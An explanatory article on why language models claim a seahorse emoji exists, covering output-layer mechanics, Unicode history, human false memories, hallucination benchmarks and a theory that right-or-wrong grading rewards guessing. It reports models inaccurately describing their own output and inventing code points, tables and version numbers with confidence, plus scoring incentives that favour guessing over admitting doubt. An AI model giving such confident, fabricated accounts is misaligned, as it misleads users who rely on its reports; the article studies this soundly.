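# Why language models describe emoji and other tokens they cannot produce, and what this shows about their self-reports

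## What happens when a model is asked for an emoji that does not exist?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. In September 2025, users noticed that many models, from several companies, answered that there is a seahorse emoji and then printed a different animal. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer or phone, has never included a seahorse emoji. A model that writes "here it is" before a horse emoji is wrong about both Unicode and its own output. A model's statements about itself, including its abilities, actions, reasons and internal states, are called self-reports. The seahorse emoji is a convenient case for studying them because anyone can check the answer.

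SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that asked several models whether a seahorse emoji exists, records a typical exchange. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered yes, printed a unicorn, a horse and then an octopus, and retracted its claim. The same reply included an invented detail about version 15.1 of the emoji standard. In another SeahorseBench release, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max answered yes, printed a horse, and retracted its claim.

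### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these fixed units. A token is often a word, but sometimes part of a word or a few bytes. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which its developers fix before training. It usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and even "Yes" and "yes" are normally separate ones.

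The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then adjusts in turn. The list at one position in the text, at any stage, is called the hidden state and holds the model's intermediate result. nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a widely read blog post on an early GPT model, speculated that such a model turns its input into a guess at the next token almost at once and then uses its remaining layers to refine that guess.

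At the end of the stack sits the output layer. mlx.void.app's *The logit lens*, a tutorial chapter, presents it as a single matrix multiplication that turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The matrix has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Write *h* for the hidden state and *w*ᵢ for the row that belongs to token *i*. The score of that token, its logit, is the dot product of the two (multiply them number by number and add up the results):

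*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h*

A second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

In a toy model, hidden states have only two numbers and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "fish" with the row (1, 2), "horse" with (1, 0) and "hello" with (0, 1). If the hidden state is (3, 1), the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If "fish" is removed from the vocabulary and nothing else changes, the same hidden state gives "horse" about 88% and "hello" about 12%. The output layer scores only the tokens that exist, and their probabilities always add up to one. It therefore cannot return a blank, and the top probability can be as high as before even when the best match is poor.

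For a model to print "hello", its layers have to build a hidden state that resembles the output layer's row for "hello", as the engineer Brian Huang explains in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied a standard matrix decomposition to the output layers of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, without running the models, and found directions that favour recognisable clusters of tokens. A hidden state that points along one of these directions raises the scores of the whole cluster, which is why a near miss tends to be a related token.

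Once the model has computed the probabilities, software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats for each token in the reply. The model cannot delete a token it has already printed, so a correction can only appear after the mistake, and the reader sees both. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

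All the numbers in the layers and in the output matrix come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the numbers so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue any document, but it picks up errors from its training text along with facts. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on ratings or automatic scores of its own replies, until it answers questions in a helpful tone instead of continuing them. The model learns about emoji largely in pre-training, while its habit of answering cheerfully and offering to print one comes more from post-training.

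### What Unicode contains

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point. The fish emoji is U+1F41F, where 1F41F is a number in base sixteen. The standard does not fix the exact picture, so Apple, Google and Samsung each draw their own fish. A name can also change while the number stays the same. In January 2026, Daniel (2026) recommended changing the planned name of U+1FAEB from "face with squinting eyes" to "cracking face" in *ESR Report for UTC #186 (26Q1)*, written for Unicode's emoji working group.

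Code points and tokens are separate systems. A common emoji may have its own token, while a rarer one may take several tokens that together spell out the bytes computers store it as (the fish takes four bytes). A model with tokens for individual bytes can in principle spell any character in Unicode. But Unicode has no code point for a seahorse emoji, so there are no bytes to spell, and no sequence of tokens would make one appear on the user's screen.

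There is no seahorse emoji. Unicode rejected a proposal for one in 2018, and nobody has made a substantive attempt since, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026). The Unicode Consortium's blog says that Unicode 18.0, released on 16 September 2026, added nine emoji. None is a seahorse. The German news report *Neun neue Emojis* lists them: a pickle, a lighthouse, a meteor, a cracking face, a monarch butterfly, an eraser, a net with a handle, and two thumbs pointing left and right.

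Popular demand alone is unlikely to get a seahorse emoji added. Unicode's proposal instructions rule out petitions, social-media hashtags and anecdotal evidence as data, so the fame of the seahorse question does not count in favour of adding one.

One seahorse pictogram did exist, though outside Unicode. Matt Sephton's emoji history *Long time no sea* (2026) describes the manual of the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F, a 1988 Japanese word processor whose built-in pictograms include a small seahorse. According to Emojipedia, it is fifth in the row of zodiac animals, in the dragon's place, and the Japanese word for seahorse means roughly "the dragon's lost child". The early phone sets from SoftBank (1997) and NTT DoCoMo (1999) had no seahorse. Many people are sure they remember one on their phones, but few of them can have used this word processor, and Emojipedia is hesitant to attribute the memory to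 it.

### The episode of autumn 2025

SeahorseBench dates the start of public interest to 6 September 2025, when a user of the social network X posted a screenshot of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, failing the seahorse emoji question. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* instead credits the discovery to an X post by the AI researcher Theia Vogel. Other people tried other models almost at once. The two early SeahorseBench releases appear to date from 10 September, if their release numbers are read as computer timestamps. Each release is based on 360 calls across six entries. The site summarizes the replies as an average "delusion score" (121.33 in one release, 126.83 in the other). The transcripts are more informative than this average, because the site invented the score and it is hard to compare with other measures.

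The technology news site Futurism later took ChatGPT's answers as a sign that the most advanced models still make large factual errors, and connected them with the known eagerness of OpenAI's models to please. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, a blog post on duncan.dev, described getting a similar reply from GPT-5. It compared the question to an older popular one, how many r's are in "strawberry", which most models used to get wrong.

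Vogel also ran the most useful simple test, published in October in the post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, which mainly analyzes the models' internal layers. The test repeatedly asked each model whether a seahorse emoji exists and required a one-word answer, yes or no. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered yes every time. The results show two figures for Llama, 83% and 17%, because it spelled "yes" in two ways and the tally lists each spelling as a separate token.

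This is good evidence that the false answer was stable in those models and did not depend on the model going wrong partway through a long reply. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because a one-word format prevents a model from saying "probably" or "I'm not sure", and repeating one wording many times shows only how a model responds to that wording.

The result also does not hold for every model. The software company Opper asked five later models, including GPT-5.4, the same question in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, and all five chose "no" from the options yes, no and maybe. This is weak evidence because each model answered only once, and at least one of them, Sonar Pro, cited Emojipedia, so it did not need to know the answer already. So many web pages now discuss whether the seahorse emoji exists that a correct "no" from a recent model may only reflect how famous the episode is.

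### Three different requests

People who ask about the seahorse emoji often combine several requests, and models often respond to all of them at once. It helps to consider each request separately because they fail for different reasons.

When a model is asked whether the emoji exists, it can answer "yes" or "no." Both words are in its vocabulary, so the output layer doesn't prevent it from answering correctly. If it consistently answers "yes," the error comes from what it learned in training. "False belief" is a convenient name for this error if it means only a consistent tendency to answer and act as if the emoji existed.

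A model can describe a seahorse emoji in ordinary words, for example as a small creature with a curled tail. That description fits a seahorse, and it would fit an emoji someone might one day draw. It becomes false when the model presents it as a description of an existing emoji or adds a release version, as Kimi K2 did. Nothing in the process of generating text prevents the model from making these false claims.

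A model cannot print the emoji, because no correct character is available. It can still respond well by declining. But if its reply has already reached the point where an emoji comes next, the output layer will give its highest scores to characters that do exist, and the model will print one of those.

The false belief that a seahorse emoji exists and the wrong character usually appear together, but they are separate errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis displays replies from several models to the same request. One model began by stating that Unicode has no seahorse emoji, then suggested a horse and a wave, or a tropical fish, as substitutes. It labelled these correctly and made neither error. Another wrote "Yes!", announced the seahorse emoji and printed a merman, then stated in the next paragraph that the standard set has no seahorse. That model had enough stored information about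 Unicode to produce the correct statement, but did so only after printing the wrong character. In Vogel's test, a one-word "yes" expresses the false belief without producing a wrong character.

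## Why does the model say that the emoji exists?

A model that keeps saying a seahorse emoji exists learned that wrong answer in training. Theia Vogel suggested two possible sources, in a passage that duncan.dev quotes. The first is that many people believe they have seen a seahorse emoji, and some of them wrote about it online in text that developers used to train models. The second is that Unicode has emoji for so many sea animals that people and models could reasonably assume the seahorse has one too. Vogel introduced each idea with a "maybe", and nobody appears to have run an experiment that isolates either one.

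### People who remember a seahorse emoji

In January 2025, months before the GPT-5 screenshots spread, someone started the petition *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards* (2025), writing that "there used to be a seahorse emoji and now it's gone" and asking Unicode to bring it back. The petition has 31 signatures. In *Is there an actual seahorse emoji?*, a thread on the discussion platform Lemmy, one user joked that Unicode 12.0 had added the seahorse in 2019 in another timeline. Another was surprised to learn there is no hiking emoji either.

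People also misremember emoji other than the seahorse. Know Your Meme's *Robber Emoji* describes a Twitter user who posted a mock-up of a robber emoji with the words "i swear this emoji existed". The post received 124,800 likes.

A false memory shared by many people is often called a Mandela effect. Fiona Broome, a self-described paranormal researcher, coined the term after finding that others shared her false memory of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Prasad and Bainbridge (2022), in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, tested whether pictures can produce the same effect. They showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 well-known logos and characters, one correct and two altered, and asked them to choose the correct one. For seven of the 40, people consistently chose the same wrong version. For example, many chose a Monopoly Man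 with a monocle, though he has never worn one.

The two researchers summarised their work in *New study seeks to explain the Mandela Effect* (The Conversation). About a third of participants or fewer chose the correct version of those seven images, yet participants were very confident and said they knew the images well. People who drew the images from memory added the same wrong features.

The main result has held up. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* repeated the first experiment with 389 people and found the effect for the same seven images and for Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. It also found an error in the original statistical test, which treated choices of the correct and the wrong version as independent, although each participant could choose only one version per image. This more than doubled the apparent sample size. With the right test, the effect for one of the seven, Waldo from *Where's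 Waldo?*, narrowly missed statistical significance in the original data (p = 0.052) but was clear in the new data.

Prasad and Bainbridge found no single cause for all seven images. They tracked mouse movements to see which part of a picture people inspected, and some people chose the wrong version right after looking at the correct detail. For most of the images, people were unlikely to have seen the false version beforehand. People remember the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO with two gold legs, but one is silver. One possible cause is that films and pictures mostly show his upper body, so people fill in the rest from their knowledge that bodies usually have one colour.

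A similar process could produce a memory of a seahorse emoji, although the experiments did not test this. They used slightly altered versions of existing pictures, whereas there is no seahorse emoji. Their definition of the effect also requires many people to share one specific wrong version. According to *Long time no sea*, people who remember the seahorse emoji describe a small animal with a curled tail, usually facing left, but some remember it as yellow and others as blue or red. At least some of them may be picturing what a seahorse emoji would look like.

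The Toshiba seahorse that Matt Sephton found means that some people may remember a real picture. The manual calls its pictograms "emoji". Emojipedia adds that zodiac animals were common on Japanese devices of the period, so another device may have had a seahorse too. However, Sephton had already examined three other sets from 1988 to 1994 and found no seahorse. The discovery cannot explain the models' answers, because Sephton published it in July 2026, long after the models had begun to fail.

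People's claims about the emoji do not exactly match the models' answers. The January 2025 petition claimed that the emoji had existed and then disappeared, while GPT-5 and Claude answered that it exists now. Other people correctly wrote that there was no such emoji. In *Seahorse Emoji* (2022), a post on Apple's support forum, a user complained that the seahorse was missing while new animals that few people use kept arriving. Aziz and Cailey (2024), in *Seahorse emoji request for iPhone*, passed on a friend's complaint that the omission was "preposterous". The training text may therefore have contained claims on both sides, but nobody has published a count of them.

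### Guessing from the other sea animals

Unicode has emoji for fish, sharks, whales, dolphins, octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters, shrimp, seals and jellyfish. The second explanation is that a model that has learned this pattern could extend it to the seahorse, even without any false testimony. The petition *EMOJI INJUSTICE* starts from the same pattern but acknowledges that the seahorse is missing. It argues that Apple should support adding it because fish, octopus, crab and dolphin already have emoji.

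An illustrative calculation shows how reasonable the guess is. Suppose someone lists 13 familiar sea animals, leaving out the seahorse, and finds that 12 of them have an emoji. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next animal has one too. If *s* out of *n* cases have a property, the rule gives

P(next case has it) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the cases are interchangeable and that, before counting, every value of the underlying share *q* is equally likely. After the count, the probability of each value is proportional to *q*ˢ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of *q* under that distribution is the formula above. With 12 out of 13, the result is 13/15, or about 87%, which is odds of 6.5 to 1 in favour of a seahorse emoji.

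Now add the testimony. Suppose people are three times as likely to write that they remember the emoji if it exists as they are if it does not. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

6.5 × 3 = 19.5

Odds of 19.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 19.5/20.5, or about 95%. On these assumptions, "yes" is a sensible answer.

The result depends heavily on the list. A longer one might include the starfish, the manta ray and the sea cucumber, which have no emoji. If only 12 out of 26 animals had one, Laplace's rule would give 13/28, and the odds after the testimony would be 2.6 to 1, or about 72%. The calculation may also count the same evidence twice. If people remember a seahorse emoji only because so many other sea animals have one, they would write the same thing whether or not it existed. Their testimony would then leave the odds at 6.5 to 1. Requests to add the emoji would lower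 the odds, since people rarely ask for something already on their keyboard.

The calculation so far also leaves out the most important evidence, which is that the character itself never appears in text. If there were a seahorse emoji, people would have put it in messages, captions and emoji lists. Suppose that, if it existed, the chance of an enormous collection of web text containing no copy of it would be 1 in 10,000. If it does not exist, its absence is certain. The odds then become

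19.5 × 1/10,000 = 0.00195

The probability that the emoji exists falls from 95% to about 0.2%. Even if the chance of finding no copy of a real emoji were as high as 1 in 100, it would still fall to about 16%. Someone who could search all the training text and took the absence into account should therefore answer "no", but the models in Vogel's one-word test answered "yes" every time.

### Why the missing character does not correct the answer

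Next-token training teaches a model mainly through what the text contains. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The effect on each token's logit *z*ᵢ follows from the formula

∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ

Here *L* is the loss, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. To reduce the loss, training raises the logit of the correct token and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability.

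This provides some information about absence, but only where the model gives probability to a token that doesn't come next. In a complete list of emoji names, treating each name as one token for simplicity, the model might give "shrimp" a probability of 60% and "seahorse" 5% after "jellyfish". If the next name is "shrimp", training pushes the logit of "shrimp" up with a strength of 0.40 and that of "seahorse" down with a strength of 0.05. The downward push weakens as the probability of "seahorse" approaches zero.

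With enough copies of the list, the model may learn to recite it without a seahorse, but this does not teach it to answer "no" when asked whether the emoji exists. To answer from the list, it would have to search the names and find that the seahorse is missing, which predicting the next name never requires. Training also cannot lower the score of a seahorse character, because none exists. The most direct signal would come from documents in which someone asks the question and gets the answer "no", but people had little reason to write many of these before the question became popular.

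Training can still reward a model for keeping track of whether a text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that false statements tend to occur together. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better. The paper tests this idea in a minimal transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with one attention layer, trained on examples of four tokens each.

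If large models learn in a similar way, the other false memories in a thread would signal that a claim about a seahorse emoji is unreliable, while an ordinary conversation about phones would provide no such signal. This kind of learning depends on the statements around a claim, not on whether the claim matches the Unicode standard.

### How an experiment could separate the two explanations

The most direct test would be to train several models that differ only in their training text. Researchers would remove the claims about a seahorse emoji from one version, most of the text about other sea-animal emoji from another, and both from a third. The two explanations predict different answers if each is taken as the only cause:

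| Training text | If human claims are the cause | If generalisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Seahorse emoji claims removed | No | Yes |
| Other sea-animal emoji removed | Yes | No |
| Both removed | No | No |

If both sources matter, removing either one might make "yes" less likely without eliminating it, so the researchers would need to measure the probability of "yes" across many wordings of the question. They would also need to train each version several times, because training involves chance, and give every version the same post-training. They could ask about emoji that do exist to check whether a model had learned the subject at all, and about an emoji nobody would expect, such as a tax form, to check whether it simply tends to agree.

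Filtering the text would be difficult because a search for the exact words "seahorse emoji" would miss posts that describe the picture in other ways. It would also remove true statements, including discussions of the proposal that Unicode rejected in 2018. Those discussions could be a third source of the error, because the seahorse appears in them near Unicode version numbers and release dates, even when they correctly report the rejection. Researchers would have to remove them separately to measure their effect.

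Training large models four times would also be expensive. A cheaper study could start with an existing model and a missing emoji that nobody claims to remember. Researchers would train one copy of the model on invented memories of that emoji and another on unrelated text of the same length, then compare their answers. This would show how much testimony can change an answer, but not how much it contributed to the original seahorse error.

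The evidence slightly favours generalisation. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first known screenshot of the failure to 8 October 2024, almost a year before the question went viral. It dates the online discussion of the human false memory to the same month. Developers collect training text before they release a model, so ChatGPT probably did not learn the wrong answer from that discussion, though it could have learned it from older posts.

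Know Your Meme also mentions a Reddit user who got a similar failure in September 2025 by asking about a dragonfly emoji, which does not exist either. Unicode has emoji for many other insects, and the missing dragonfly has attracted far less attention than the missing seahorse. We would therefore expect this failure if models generalise from existing emoji, but the evidence is one screenshot. The robber emoji would make a useful comparison because many people say they remember it. Testing both emoji on models without web search would be much cheaper than training new models.

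### How the answers changed

Once people began to write about the failure, many more web pages stated directly that there is no seahorse emoji. After Vogel's post appeared, the technology news site heise compared several chatbots in *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*. GPT-5 produced the familiar series of wrong emoji, and Claude did not do much better. Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and referred to the blog post explaining the phenomenon, and Gemini also mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit. These two may have found the information through a web search, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what the underlying models had learned.

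Opper's *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?* put the question to six models from early 2026, then had them read and discuss each other's answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro also correctly answered no. Kimi K2.5, a newer version of the Moonshot AI model that had failed in 2025, insisted that Unicode 12.0 had added the emoji in 2019 as U+1F9AD, which is the code point for the seal. The version and year match the joke on Lemmy, but this may be a coincidence.

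Kimi K2.5 also began with a "yes" when Opper asked the same six models a slightly reworded question in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, this time saying that Unicode had approved the emoji in 2018. After reading the other answers, it changed to "no" and said that it had confused the 2018 proposal with an approval. This explanation fits the idea that true reports about the proposal contributed to the error, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence for the cause. The retraction does show that the model could answer correctly once it had the correct information.

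A model that correctly answers that there is no seahorse emoji can still accept a request worded as if there were one. In Opper's *Please present to me a simple message containing a seahorse emoji*, the same six models all chose "Present the seahorse emoji" over "This is not an option". Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro mentioned that no such emoji exists. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did not, although all three had answered "no" to the direct question. Kimi K2.5 printed a squid. Because the second option was so odd, the vote reveals little about what the models had learned.

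Opper's tests are informal single runs that cover only the seahorse. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of 2026 models on other missing emoji. Such a test would matter because articles about this episode mostly repeat that there is no seahorse emoji, and a model trained on them can answer correctly about the seahorse but still say that Unicode has a dragonfly emoji.

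## Why does it supply confident details instead of admitting doubt?

Models often add many details to a wrong "yes". In one reply on SeahorseBench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b said that the seahorse emoji is officially part of Unicode and included a table giving its name as SEAHORSE, its code point as U+1F99B and its date of introduction as Unicode 13.0, in 2020. A second table describes how the emoji looks on each platform: slightly cartoonish with a curved body and a long tail on Apple's phones, more realistic on Google's, and flat with a subtle gradient on Windows. The reply also lists common uses, such as a metaphor for "small but mighty".

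U+1F99B is the code point of the hippopotamus, but the character printed in the table is a seal. Unicode added the seal in version 13.0, so the table's version number is correct for the seal but not for U+1F99B.

The same model could also produce words of doubt. In another run of the same question, its output reads like working notes. It keeps repeating "I'm not sure" while printing dolphin emoji, and the recorded text breaks off without an answer.

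### How one wrong answer leads to others

Because each new token depends on the text so far, the probability of a whole reply is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Once a reply begins with "Yes! The seahorse emoji exists", it resembles an entry on an emoji reference site, which gives a name, a code point, a version and often a design for each platform. A row labelled "Unicode code point" almost always continues with a code point rather than "unknown", so a model that has learned this pattern will produce one.

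Some of the details would be good guesses if the emoji existed. A seahorse emoji would probably be named SEAHORSE and belong to the animals and nature category. The curved body and long tail follow from the animal's shape, and "flat with a subtle gradient" would fit almost any emoji.

The code point is a much worse guess. Unicode gave many of its newer animal emoji numbers that begin with 1F98, 1F99 or 1F9A, and U+1F99B falls in that range. But nothing about a seahorse suggests a particular number. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 48 numbers in the range, each would get about 2%. The software would still pick one, and it would look as certain as the name, so a reader cannot tell from the text which details had strong support and which were close to random.

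### How often models describe things that do not exist

Fluent, plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis are commonly called hallucinations. To measure them on a large scale, Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked 21 models about things that do not exist. They built 62,411 invented concepts, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are entities, such as events, places and creative works. (One sentence in the paper gives 25,890 entities, which does not fit the total.)

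Their program made each term by taking a real one from medicine, science or law and replacing half of its words with other real words or with blends. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It made each entity by joining a common pattern of two or three words to a rarer word or phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

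Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and kept only those with no exact match in any of four capitalisations. A phrase missing from Dolma can still name something real, especially if the name was coined after the collection ends in 2023. Two fluent English speakers also compared a sample with rare real concepts. They rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real ones, and the invented entities as equally plausible but less specific.

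The models answered four kinds of question about each concept: whether it exists, what it means, when it arose or took place, and where. The last three assume that it exists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each reply for abstention, such as admitting doubt, pointing out a problem with the question or asking for context. All other replies counted as hallucinations. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels matched those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

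Six core models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered questions about the full set. They treated the invented concept as real in 16.2% of replies to questions about existence and 33.4% of replies to questions about meaning. The rates differed more between models than between question types. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of replies, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1%, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%.

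The table shows the percentage of hallucinated replies for four of the 21 models on a sample of 1,200 invented entities. The other 17 answered questions about smaller samples.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
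| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

In replies that reached a final answer, GPT-OSS 20B, the model that invented the seahorse tables, accepted fewer than one in twenty made-up entities when asked directly whether they exist, but supplied a place for four in five when asked where they were. The wording of the question mattered much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less about dates and places than about existence. Questions that take existence for granted therefore greatly increase invention in some models, but not in all.

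Larger models were not always more reliable. In the Qwen 3 family, results generally improved up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B explained the meaning of invented terms in 50.9% of cases, compared with 26.4% for the 8B model. Specialist training had mixed effects. The medical model MedGemma 4B hallucinated about half as often as the general model it came from (47.2% against 90.1%), but the legal model SaulLM-7B hallucinated more often than its general counterpart (89.7% against 63.8%).

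A low rate may only mean that a model declines many questions. Jung and Gonen checked for this by also asking about common real concepts. Most models abstained more on the invented concepts than on the real ones. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Part of their good result may come from general caution rather than an ability to detect what is missing.

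A model that declines to answer can still make up details. Researchers checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 17.2% included false information about a related concept. In the seahorse case, a model might correctly say that the emoji doesn't exist and then give the wrong code point for the tropical fish emoji.

For these invented concepts, the direct question was on average the safest one to ask. With the seahorse emoji, even the direct question failed, as in Theia Vogel's one-word test. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but models may accept the seahorse emoji because it is far more plausible than the invented concepts. A model has little reason to think that a phrase like "entermolecule chemistry" names anything, and some of the invented entities, such as the "Delta Air train crash", are hard to believe.

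The results may also not hold for the leading models of 2026, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat services with web search often correctly decline to answer, probably because the search finds nothing. They argue that the problem remains for rare terms that return a few results, and in places such as hospitals where privacy can rule out a search.

### Why predicting text produces plausible errors

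*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why such errors arise. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Its main idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors, because a model that generates text can also serve as a classifier.

Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now build a test in which half of the examples come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from *E*, each with equal probability. To use the model as a classifier, call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid") and err for the share of errors in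 the text that the model generates. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Let *A* be the set of all texts that the classifier calls valid. Then δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to *A* and the share of the training text that falls in *A*. It measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's probabilities and the actual frequencies.

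The proof is short. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake: it rejects valid texts outside *A* and accepts errors inside *A*. Each half of the test has the same weight, so, with *p*(*A*) as the share of the training text in *A*,

2 × err_iiv = (1 − *p*(*A*)) + (number of errors in *A*)/|*E*|

Every error in *A* has a model probability above 1/|*E*|, so the last term is no larger than the probability that the model generates an error in *A*. The first term, 1 − *p*(*A*), is within δ of the probability that the model generates a text outside *A*. Such a text is either an error or valid. Each valid text outside *A* has a model probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding these bounds gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ, which is the formula above rearranged.

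For example, a question about someone's birthday can get 364 wrong dates or two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is zero, at least 19.5% of the model's replies will be wrong dates.

The result depends on calibration, but not on the model's architecture or on next-token prediction. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it does not match its training text, so δ is large and the formula allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The formula therefore applies most directly to a model after pre-training and before post-training.

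The errors should be most common for facts that follow no pattern. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already studied this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The newer theorem also allows for "I don't know" replies in the training text, and it subtracts correction terms from the minimum error rate. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, that minimum falls from 20% to about 18%.

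This theory fits the invented details of the seahorse reply fairly well. Grammar, table layout and the format of a code point all follow patterns, and the model got them right. The digits of a code point only partly follow a pattern. The model can learn the digits for a real emoji because many web pages repeat them, but there are no correct digits to learn for a seahorse emoji because it doesn't exist.

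The theory says much less about the wrong "yes". A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with exactly one correct answer among *C* choices, where opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the given type can achieve:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × opt

With two choices, this reduces to err ≥ opt, meaning that a model will answer wrongly at least as often as the best possible classifier of its type. This bound gives no particular reason to expect an error about the seahorse emoji. The paper lists false claims in the training text as a separate cause of errors, which would include human memories of the emoji.

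### What grading rewards

Post-training could teach a model to admit doubt, and developers do train models to decline some questions. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is unsure of an answer can therefore improve its score by guessing, but not by admitting doubt.

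Let *c* be the probability that an answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess has an expected score of *c* and "I don't know" has a score of 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance is worth making. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of answering becomes

*c* − *L*(1 − *c*)

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 4*c* − 3, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 80% the expected score is 0.2 points, and at 60% it is −0.6. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

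Such a rule would discourage a model from inventing a code point for the seahorse emoji, but it would still reward the mistaken, confident "yes" when the model is asked whether the emoji exists. The illustrative calculation in the previous section gave the emoji a 95% chance of existing before taking the missing character into account. With a penalty of 3, a "yes" at that confidence has an expected score of 0.8 points, while a code point with a 2% chance of being right has an expected score of about −2.9.

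*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives an example of how accuracy scores can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

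They propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, combined with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty.

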